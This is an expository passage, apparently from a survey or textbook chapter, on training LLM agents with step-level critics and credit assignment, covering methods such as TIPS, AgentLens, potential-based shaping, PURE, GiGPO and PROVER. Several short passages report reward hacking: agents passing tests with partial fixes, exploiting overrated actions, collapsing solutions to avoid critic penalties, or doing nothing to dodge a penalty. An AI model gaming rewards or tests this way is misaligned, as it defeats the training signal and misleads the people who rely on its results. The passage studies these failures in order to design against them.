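*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic without provided step labels. In its method, TIPS, the critic reads an attempt, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then judges whether the attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 if that final judgment is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. But GRPO assigns credit to the whole response, so when careful checking of the steps leads to the right judgment, training strengthens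 the checking too.

The table compares first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench with F1 scores on ProcessBench, a similar test for mathematics. F1 here combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Critic | Agent tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 42.5 → 45.0 | 63.8 → 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 43.7 → 49.1 | 60.3 → 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 41.5 → 46.0 | not in this comparison |

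The gains on agent tasks are 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 points, but they vary by benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 17.2 points on GAIA, which accounts for nearly all of its average gain, and lost 3.2 on HotpotQA. The training attempts came from the same four benchmarks, with close copies of the test tasks removed, so the effect on unfamiliar kinds of task is unknown.

Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the difference from mathematics with a bound from information theory. Let *D* be the true outcome, *Y* the true step labels, *Z* the critic's written reasoning and *X* what the critic has already picked up from the attempt before it starts to reason. Then

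$$I(Z;Y \mid X) \ge H(D \mid X) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, X)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning must contain about the steps. On the right, the first term is the critic's initial uncertainty about the outcome. The second depends on the error rate $P_e$ of its final judgments, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew every step label.

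Suppose successes and failures are equally common and the critic starts with no information about the outcome, so the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of its judgments are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so the third term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. An agent, however, can fail because it never ran a necessary search, in which case there may be no wrong step to find. The step labels might therefore leave an 80% chance of one outcome and a 20% chance of the other. The third term is then 0.72 bits, the right side is negative, and the bound no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

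A critic can also learn to judge outcomes without learning to locate errors. Qwen2.5-7B's final judgments on mathematics kept improving during training, while its step-level score peaked early and then fell. Written reasoning made a large difference for Qwen3-4B, which gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench when it reasoned first and 0.7 when it produced only labels.

These experiments also raise doubts about implicit rewards, which split an outcome among steps using a model's probabilities. An implicit critic built on Qwen3-4B and trained on 197,000 labelled solutions scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while Qwen3-4B without this training scored 63.8 when asked to judge the steps. A low implicit reward is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, though implicit rewards could still be useful for training because they are meant to measure progress.

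*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic to judge whole coding attempts. The critic first learned to imitate explanations GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. Reinforcement learning then rewarded judgments that agreed with the unit tests. On 43,445 attempts at issues kept out of training, accuracy was 57% for the original model, 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning.

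After imitation, the critic was no more accurate than one that approved everything, since 66% of these attempts had succeeded. The original model approved almost every attempt for which it gave a readable answer, and recognized only 51 of 14,704 failures. The final critic recognized 64% of them. All attempts came from one coding model, and Hu and Chong left out any longer than 64,000 tokens. Accuracy may not carry over to other settings, since critics trained on benchmarks can score near chance on real-world outcomes.

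### Passing the tests after a poor process

TIPS and SWE-Critix both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often coding agents pass the tests after a poor process. Its program labels each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping, and merges several passing attempts at a task into a graph of successful routes. It then scores other attempts on how well they match these routes and how orderly they are. Reading code, editing it and testing it in that order scores well, while repeated backtracking and blind retries score badly.

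Of 1,136 passing attempts at 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 122 (10.7%) fell below the cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues call these "Lucky Passes". Their share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. They fall into five groups:

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent kept trying similar things until one worked | 42 |
| It fixed part of the problem, and the tests missed the rest | 41 |
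| It made a short fix and never checked it | 19 |
| It found a valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| It explored far more than necessary | 5 |

The outcome label is doubtful only in the 41 partial fixes, or 3.6% of all passes. The 15 unusual solutions are fine, and the method marks them down mainly for differing from other successful attempts. In the remaining cases, a reward of 1 is right for the patch but too high for many of the steps. When lucky passes included blind retries, each run of retries wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in the best attempts.

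An outcome of 0 also penalizes many reasonable steps, because about 55% of failed attempts stayed fairly close to a route that had worked. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs. Sahoo and colleagues took the cutoff for lucky passes from a pilot study, where it separated passing from failing attempts, and did not have people judge the individual attempts.

### When the record cannot show whether a step helped

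Noise of this kind averages out over enough attempts, but the ambiguity in the earlier example of a server with two hidden modes does not. Zhang gives the proof in numbers. Suppose each mode occurs half the time, and the agent retries only in mode 1 and always succeeds. Two different servers fit this record, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| | Retry in mode 1 | Retry in mode 2 | No retry in mode 1 | No retry in mode 2 | Average effect of retrying |
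|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − ½ = +½ |
| Server B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ − 1 = −½ |

Both servers return a success in the two cases the logs contain. But retrying raises the chance of success by one half on server A and lowers it by one half on server B, so a critic that learns from text, actions and outcomes cannot tell whether retrying helps or hurts.

The remedy is to restore the state before the step and try both actions. The quantity to estimate is

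$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same restored state}\right]$$

where *a* is the action the agent took and *a′* is a stated alternative. Zhang proves that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased estimate of Δ, provided both branches continue under the same agent, time limit, success test and rules for randomness. The answer depends on the alternative. Retrying may be better than giving up and worse than waiting a minute.

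Identical runs can end differently even from a restored environment, so Zhang recommends repeating some of them to measure the noise. PROVER's fresh continuations also count as replay evidence if it restores the full state. Without replay, we can identify an action's effect from logs only if both the action and its alternative occurred in comparable states and nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice and the result.

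A critic's score is a prediction, which Zhang ranks as weaker evidence unless somebody has checked it against replays. In AgentProcessBench, experts with access to official solutions labeled whether a step looked right to them, so their labels don't measure the step's effect either. The server example does not show how often hidden state misleads critics. The problem is probably smaller in a sealed code repository, where the agent can inspect most of what matters, than on the live web.

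### Ranking and calibration

A critic's prediction may be useful without working as a probability. For example, a critic can reliably rank good attempts above bad ones but assign a 95% chance of success to attempts that succeed 60% of the time. Ranking and calibration therefore need separate measures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

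$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose two critics score five attempts at the bug, three of which succeeded. A third "critic" always predicts the average success rate:

| Attempt | Outcome | Critic A | Critic B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
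| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Three successes and two failures make six pairs. Critic A orders five of them correctly and reverses only attempts 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Its squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.17. Critic B puts the attempts in the same order, so it would be just as good for best-of-N selection, but its scores are worse than the constant as probabilities.

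A third measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success in each group. It needs many more than five attempts. It can also be misleading alone, since the constant forecast has an ECE of zero here despite giving every attempt the same probability. The constant forecast is also a benchmark for the Brier score. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds, always predicting *p* gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*).

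### Correcting confidence before a step runs

A critic that scores an action before the agent carries it out cannot see the result. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, give it the results of similar past actions instead. The critic is a language model that receives no further training. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. A program searches a bank of past steps for those whose task, situation and action share the most wording with the present ones. It retrieves two that turned out productive and two that did not.
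2. The critic reads these four records along with the task, the history so far and a warning if the agent is repeating itself. Each record includes the confidence that the critic stated at the time, so the critic can see where it was too optimistic. It then states the probability that the new action will advance the task.
3. When the attempt is over, a language model reads all of it and labels every step productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and the majority decides.
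4. The program adds the steps to the bank, with their labels, results and original confidence. The bank starts empty and never changes during an attempt, so later results cannot leak into earlier scores.

Suppose an agent proposes changing a default setting, and a similar change that the critic scored 0.9 broke another module last week. That failure is a reason to give the new change a lower score.

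Zeng and colleagues tested the experience bank on recorded web tasks (Mind2Web), live websites (Mind2Web-Live), phone apps (AMEX) and shell commands (InterCode-Bash), with three language models. They compared it with six methods that need no training. Some use the model's token probabilities, and others ask the model how confident it is. The experience bank had or tied for the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model. The table shows how the results change when a GPT-5.4 critic that reasons before stating its confidence is also given the bank.

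| Benchmark | Productive steps | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 19.4% | 0.46 → 0.18 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 30.3% | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.23 | 0.21 |
| AMEX | 68.7% | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.22 |
| InterCode-Bash | 40.9% | 0.34 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.64 | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.24 |

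The last column follows from the share of productive steps. A constant forecast would have a Brier score at least as good as the bank's on all four benchmarks, and in eleven of the twelve combinations overall. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the bank, because a new deployment would not know the right constant and could not use it to choose which steps to review. Still, the bank mostly corrects severe overconfidence and does not yet produce sharp probabilities.

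An ablation on Mind2Web gave a similar result. Removing the bank raised the ECE from 0.18 to 0.32 but lowered AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.67. Retrieving only productive examples gave an ECE of 0.24, so including failures also helps. The labels that a language model assigns afterwards seem good enough on this benchmark, since replacing them with the true ones lowered the ECE by only 0.007.

The strict test labels may understate the benefit. On Mind2Web, any action that differs from the recorded one counts as unproductive, even if it would have worked. When GPT-5.4 judged the steps more leniently, the GPT-5.4 critic had a Brier score of 0.16, clearly better than the 0.22 for a constant prediction, and an AUROC of 0.84. But GPT-5.4 had also labelled the steps in the bank, so the agreement may be partly due to using the same model as critic, judge and labeller.

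Ranking steps by the critic's confidence is already somewhat useful. On Mind2Web, keeping only the top half raises the share of productive steps from 19.4% to 28.8%, compared with 23.4% for the critic without a bank. In a simulation where a perfect reviewer corrects the three lowest-confidence steps in each task, 23.7% of tasks end with every step right. That figure would be 34.9% if the reviewer always corrected steps that were actually wrong.

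### Estimating success from one finished attempt

Language models are usually far too confident when asked directly whether the result of an attempt can be trusted. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) splits this question into smaller ones that a model can check against the trajectory. The method needs no training data or repeated attempts.

For the software bug, the starting claim is that the agent completed its task. A language model breaks this into claims that must all be true, such as that the reported error no longer occurs and that nothing else broke. It then searches the trajectory for evidence and marks each item as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A successful run of the script that reproduced the error supports the first claim. If the agent gave up running the full test suite, the second claim remains unverified. In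 separate calls, a model estimates the probability of each claim from the evidence, and the program multiplies these probabilities. If the two estimates are 0.95 and 0.60, the estimated chance of success is 0.57.

King and colleagues tested this on 2,094 attempts by three agent models at harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, business software tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym and long tasks from SkillsBench. The table compares asking Qwen-3.8 27B directly with using the same model to build and score the graph.

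| Benchmark | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39.2% | 0.49 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SkillsBench | 48.9% | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.25 |

Calibration improves greatly, but ranking does not, and on SWE-bench Verified ranking gets worse. With Claude Code as the agent framework, the graph's AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for the direct question, although its ECE was again lower (0.11 against 0.19). The Brier scores are about the same as those from always predicting the success rate. Another baseline, which uses a second model's probability for the agent's last action, shows why a low ECE is not enough. On SWE-bench Verified, it had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.47. Its estimates stayed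 near the average success rate and did almost nothing to separate successful attempts from failed ones.

Multiplication probably accounts for part of the improvement in calibration. The product treats the claims as independent, so small doubts about many claims can produce a low final estimate. In one successful attempt to enrol an employee in health insurance, the claims about the main task scored 0.93 to 0.96 each, yet the final estimate was 0.58. When King and colleagues built the graph but asked for a single overall probability, the ECE on a development set was 0.35. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10.

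The graph also lets a user see where a low estimate comes from. In another successful attempt, the agent entered an invalid status, the system rejected it, and the agent corrected the mistake. The evidence included the rejection but not the correction. One claim therefore scored 0.10 and the final estimate was 0.08, but a user who checked that step could overrule it. An estimate costs $0.04 to $0.07, while an attempt costs between $0.15 and $1.06 on average.

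These results give little reason to prefer the graph to a direct question when choosing among several attempts at the same bug. The graph is more useful for deciding whether to accept a single result. King and colleagues measured this with a score that rewards accepting successes and heavily penalizes accepting failures with high confidence. A user who accepts nothing scores zero. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the direct question scored −0.57 and the graph scored 0.08.

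## How do step scores enter the training update?

Training needs less from a critic than deciding whether to trust a single result does. The scores only have to improve on the outcome as a guide, and errors on single steps can average out over many attempts. The simplest method adds the scores to the advantage that GRPO computes from outcomes:

$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \lambda\,\tilde{s}_{i,t}$$

Here $\hat{A}_i$ is the outcome advantage of attempt *i*, which is the same for all its steps. The second term contains the normalized score of step *t*, that is, the critic's score minus the mean of the scores it is compared with, divided by their standard deviation. The weight λ determines how much the critic counts. (It is unrelated to the λ that mixed outcomes and predictions in the labels of Xi and colleagues.)

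### One step from each of four attempts

Take the four attempts at the bug with outcomes 1, 1, 0 and 0, and suppose the critic scores the step in which each attempt first opens a source file. The third attempt opened the right file and failed later because of a careless edit. The fourth opened an unrelated file. The scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.27. With λ = 0.5, the totals are:

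| Attempt | Outcome advantage | Step score | Normalized score | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.9 | +0.93 | +1.46 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.7 | +0.19 | +1.09 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.8 | +0.56 | −0.72 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.67 | −1.84 |

Outcomes alone gave both failed attempts −1. With the critic's term added, training discourages opening the unrelated file about two and a half times as strongly as opening the right one, but it still discourages both. The advantage of opening the right file would become positive only if λ exceeded about 1.8, and the critic's term for the fourth attempt would then be three times as large as the outcome term.

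Without normalization, every step would get a bonus, including the one that scored 0.2. Normalized scores add up to zero, so penalties for some steps balance the bonuses for others. They also provide a training signal when all attempts fail. The outcome advantages would then be zero, but the four steps would still get +0.46, +0.09, +0.28 and −0.84.

A developer could instead add the step rewards to the outcome reward first and give every step the normalized total, but this loses the information about which step earned what. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using an agent that searches once and then answers. The agent gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time with separate advantages and 33.5% with merged rewards. With outcome rewards alone, it scored zero because it stopped making working search calls, so that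 baseline is not very informative.

Their GRPO variant samples *G* alternatives at every step, so *K* steps require $G^{K-1}$ attempts in total. With eight alternatives and five steps, that is 4,096 attempts. For longer searches, they used PPO with step rewards from a language model, which raised the share of exact answers from 43.2% to 44.7%, averaged over seven sets of questions. A version that trained on each step as a separate example reached only 29.3%. Such versions often earned high step rewards but low outcome rewards.

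### Why adding up scores favours long attempts

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that point on, because a step can be valuable for what it makes possible later. If the rewards are positive scores, longer attempts collect more of them. Suppose a critic gives 0.5 to every harmless step. An agent that fixes a bug in ten steps collects 6, including 1 for the outcome, while an agent that rereads files for forty steps and fails collects 20.

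This problem also appeared in 1998, when researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops and collect the reward repeatedly. Shifting the scores below zero creates the opposite problem. If each step scores -0.5, an agent that is unlikely to succeed does best by giving up at once.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The developer assigns each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which could be a critic's estimate of the chance of success. Each step then earns the change in potential:

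$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discounted total over an attempt with *T* steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. With γ = 1, any loop that returns to the same state earns exactly zero, which Brown University (2024) gives as the intuition behind the theorem in its course slides.

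The potential of every final state must also be zero. The total is then −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every attempt at the task, however long it takes and however it ends. The same calculation from any later state gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where *Q′* is the action value with the added rewards. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order and their advantages stay the same.

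Suppose the potential is 0.40 at the start, 0.55 once the parser file is open and 0.80 once there is a plausible patch. With γ = 1, the two steps earn +0.15 and +0.25. Submitting the patch ends the attempt and sets the potential to 0, so this step earns −0.80 plus the outcome reward, for a total of +0.20 if the tests pass and −0.80 if they fail. Without the final −0.80, the agent would keep +0.40 for a patch that looks good but fails. Because the potential here is the true chance of success, the reward for opening the parser file equals that step's advantage, +0.15.

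Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary, meaning that any other kind of added reward can change the best behaviour in some environment. But this method, called potential-based shaping, cannot help plain GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole attempts at the same task. Shaping adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to every total, so the advantages don't change. The method is useful only if training credits steps separately.

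### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about the best possible behaviour, which training may never reach. A bad potential can still lead the agent in the wrong direction throughout training.

A learned critic also changes during training. The intermediate terms cancel only if the critic gives a state the same potential when the agent arrives and when it leaves, which holds if one frozen version of the critic scores the whole attempt. If the developer updates the critic partway through an attempt, the terms don't fully cancel, and the agent may learn to pursue the reward that remains. The training program also has to set the potential of finished attempts to zero, because a critic will usually give a promising final state a high score.

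Most step scores are not changes in potential. Scores for how sensible a step looks and scores normalized within a group need not cancel out. Choudhury's agent trained directly on its critic's scores, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover it, and it learned to exploit actions that the critic overrated.

### A learned value for each step

PPO uses the same kind of difference, with the learned value *V* as the potential. For a single step, its advantage estimate is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and the value after the last step is zero. But most implementations for language models treat each token as a separate action. A token adds at most one word to the text, while a reply from the environment can add a long block at once, and *V* has to predict the return after both.

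*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) predicts the value once per step, after the environment has replied, and gives the agent's whole next response a single advantage. This also makes discounting practical. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away shrinks to 0.004% of its value, so token-level PPO has to use no discount. With 0.99 per step, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value.

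In Sokoban, Turn-PPO reached an average reward of 2.29 with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.93 for token-level PPO. With 7 billion parameters, the rewards were 3.74 and 2.90. GRPO training crashed with both models. In WebShop, the smaller model's rewards differed little, at 0.75 with Turn-PPO, 0.73 with token-level PPO and 0.72 with GRPO. Turn-PPO takes no more computation than token-level PPO.

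### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary step scores but combines them differently. Its method, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step in an attempt, credits that step and every earlier one with its score, and gives later steps zero. Each step's credit therefore stays within the range of a single score, however long the attempt.

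In practice they use a softened minimum. It multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, only the lowest score keeps any weight. The table shows this effect on four steps that a critic scored between −1 and 1.

| Step | Score | Sum | Minimum | Softened minimum, *T* = 1 |
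|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right file | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.01 |
| Reproduce the error | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Change the default setting | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.23 |
| Run a test | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.11 |

With the sum, the bad edit has a positive total because of the good step after it. The strict minimum assigns equal blame to the first three steps. The softened minimum assigns most of the blame to the edit and almost none to finding the file.

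Cheng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. When the update used the sum of step scores, training collapsed almost at once. In one example, the update strongly favoured the opening steps, where the model plans its solution and the critic rarely gives low scores. The model was therefore learning to plan without solving anything. When the update used the minimum step score instead, training on the critic's scores alone matched training on verified answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best model, which was trained with verified answers added for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

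Taking the minimum does not prevent every kind of reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues also saw models reduce their solutions to a single step or none, which leaves the critic fewer steps to penalize. Like the critic of Jia and colleagues, the rule suits agents less well than mathematics, because an agent can often undo a mistake, but the rule still penalizes it afterward.

### When can a progress reward revive a failed group?

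GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, work out when a second signal can help. They write an attempt's reward as *R* = *O* + βΦ, where *O* is the outcome and Φ is now the credit for progress over the whole attempt. Its variance within the group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

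If all attempts fail, the first and last terms are zero. The agent then learns only if it makes different amounts of progress across the attempts and the progress signal reflects the difference. Suppose the agent earns credit for reproducing the error. If none of the four attempts reproduces it, the credit changes nothing. If two do, they get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it produces these same values for any positive β, and even a tiny bonus counts as much as a full outcome. Li and Shi avoid this by normalizing the two signals separately before combining them.

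Scores must vary within a group to be useful, but variance is not enough, since random scores vary too. The progress credit is also not covered by the guarantee of potential-based shaping. A potential that ends at zero adds the same total to every attempt, so it creates no variance within a group. To provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, the scores must therefore reward some failures more than others, and the agent might learn to collect that reward without finishing the task.

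Li and Shi argue that programs can detect forbidden actions more reliably than they can detect progress. They penalized destructive commands while training a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 when trained on outcomes alone. Success rates were low in both cases (9.7% and 12.2%), and the difference was within the variation between runs. In a separate test, a penalty without an outcome reward reduced success to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

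### Labels for what a step does

A single score cannot easily express the difference between exploring and wasting time. Reading a failing test for the first time repairs nothing, and neither does reading it for the fourth time, but the first reading is useful. *TRIAGE* (2026) therefore has a language model assign each step one of four roles and replaces the score with a fixed number *c*:

| Role | Example | *c* |
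|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | An edit that makes a test pass | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Reading a failing test for the first time | +0.5 |
| No progress | A harmless command that has no effect | −0.1 |
| Regression | A wrong edit, or looking up known information again | −0.5 |

The labelling model sees up to five steps on either side but not the outcome. The training program adds λ*c* to the GRPO advantage, with λ = 0.4 for search questions and 0.2 otherwise, and then normalizes the result across the batch. With λ = 0.2, a wrong edit in a successful attempt goes from +1 to +0.9 before this normalization. These are small corrections, but they had a large effect on the success of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

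| Training method | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 43.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a progress score | 84.8% | 45.9% | 72.1% |
| GRPO with roles | 87.5% | 48.1% | 77.2% |
| Roles, no penalty for regression | 81.4% | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| Roles, labelled without reasoning | 76.8% | 45.0% | 65.4% |

In the second row, the same labelling model gives a single number between −1 and 1, so comparing that row with the third isolates the benefit of the roles. Most of that benefit comes from penalizing regressions. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages of ten training runs, while each search figure comes from one run.

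The last row suggests that an unreliable critic can be worse than none. When the labelling model answered without reasoning first, the agent did worse than with plain GRPO on two of the three tasks. On a sample of 135 steps labelled by people, the model's F1 score for regressions in successful attempts was 86% with reasoning and 29% without. Only 35 of the steps were regressions of this kind, so both figures are rough, but the gap is large.

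### Comparing steps taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) obtains a step term without a critic. The method, GiGPO, looks through a group of attempts for environment states that occur more than once and compares what followed each time. In the notation of *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), the step advantage is

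$$\hat{A}_t^i = \frac{R_t^i - \mu_{\tilde{s}}}{\sigma_{\tilde{s}}}$$

where $R_t^i$ is the discounted reward that followed step *t* of attempt *i*. The mean and standard deviation cover all steps taken from the same state $\tilde{s}$. GiGPO adds this to the outcome advantage with a weight ω, which does the same job as λ. As *State2State* (2026) notes, the comparison requires no further continuations.

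GiGPO can find wasted steps even in a successful attempt. Suppose an agent leaves a shop's search page, wanders for five steps, returns to the same page and buys the right item three steps later. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the discounted reward is 0.95⁸, or 0.66, from the first visit and 0.95³, or 0.86, from the second. If these are the only two visits in the group, the step that began the detour gets −1 and the step that led directly to the purchase gets +1.

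In the TRIAGE experiments, GiGPO reached 87.8% on ALFWorld and 74.3% on WebShop, compared with 79.6% and 70.1% for GRPO. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* found less consistent gains with newer and smaller Qwen models. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored higher than GRPO on ALFWorld (97.0% vs. 93.8%) but lower on WebShop (40.9% vs. 45.7%).

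GiGPO depends on states recurring. In search tasks, the retrieved documents are part of the state and almost never match, so GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Edited code repositories probably rarely match either. Comparing environment states produces more matches than comparing whole histories, which Choudhury found rarely recur, but it also groups agents that have learned different things on the way to the same page.

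### Testing a critic's suspicions

PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions*, uses a critic only to decide where to measure. It works on groups in which some attempts succeed, but fewer than half:

1. A language model compares one successful attempt with the failed ones and can search the failed ones for details. It picks up to four consecutive steps that may have made the difference.
2. The program restores the environment to its state before these steps and runs eight continuations with the current agent. It does the same from the state after them.
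3. If more continuations succeed from the later state, the program adds the difference in success rates to the advantage of the chosen steps. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the bug succeed. PROVER doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. The model picks the steps in which one successful attempt reproduced the error. If three of eight continuations succeed when started before these steps, and six of eight succeed when started after them, the steps' advantage rises by 0.375 to +1.125. The rest of the attempt stays at +0.75.

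With a 2-billion-parameter model, average success across ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 60.1% to 64.4%. GRPO with an equal number of additional attempts did no better than ordinary GRPO. When the segment was chosen at random instead of by the critic, the larger model's success fell to 59.7%, so the critic's choice matters. The continuations and other changes increased generated tokens by only 2.4% to 16.8%.

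With eight continuations on each side, the measured difference has a standard error of up to 0.25. Since the program discards negative results, even steps with no effect get a small bonus on average. The critic probably limits this problem, because 62.5% of its choices on search questions had a positive result, compared with 19.5% of random ones.

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from failed attempts instead. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions, and a critic scores them and the original from 0 to 1. If the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the program restores the state, takes the alternative and lets the agent finish the task itself. It keeps the alternative only if the attempt now succeeds.

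The training update uses direct preference optimization (DPO) and contains no advantage term. DPO makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. Here the two responses are the verified alternative and the agent's original action in the same situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both the stronger model and the critic.

An 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 research questions from GAIA. DPO with the same critic's scores at every step and no verification reached only 38.9%. The ablations separate the two parts of the method:

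| Choice of steps | Success | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and verification | 49.5% | 671 |
| Verification only | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Critic only | 43.6% | 4,126 |

The first two rows differ by a single question. Verification accounts for most of the quality improvement, while the critic mainly saves work. Some of the improvement also comes from the stronger model's actions. When both actions in each pair came from the agent itself, success rose to 42.7%, a gain about half as large as the full one.

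One successful continuation is weak evidence that a step was decisive, because the agent might also have succeeded on a second try with its original action, and the procedure does not check this. PROVER's comparison of success rates before and after the steps is a better test, though it requires more continuations for each segment.

### Replacing poor steps during an attempt

A critic can also change the experience that the agent learns from. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the problem that a vague search query fills the agent's context with irrelevant results, which make its next query worse. A penalty after the attempt comes too late to prevent this.

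As soon as the environment responds to a step, the critic scores the step from 0 to 10 and writes a short critique. If the score is 3 or lower, the program returns to the state before the step, a model uses the critique to write a better action, and the agent continues from there. In each group of eight attempts, four use this procedure and four run normally, so training includes a representative sample of what the agent does on its own.

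The replacement actions are not what the agent would have written, so training on them at full strength can destabilize it. Gao and colleagues multiply the update for each token by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the agent gives that token. Tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 therefore have little effect. Gao and colleagues also exclude the replaced steps from training if the attempt fails despite the replacements.

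ProCeedRL was compared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using larger groups for DAPO to match the computation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ProCeedRL averaged 37.3% correct answers across five sets of search questions, against 33.5% for DAPO. On unfamiliar ALFWorld households, it scored 55.2%, against 53.2% for DAPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ProCeedRL scored lower than DAPO on those households, at 23.3% against 24.1%.

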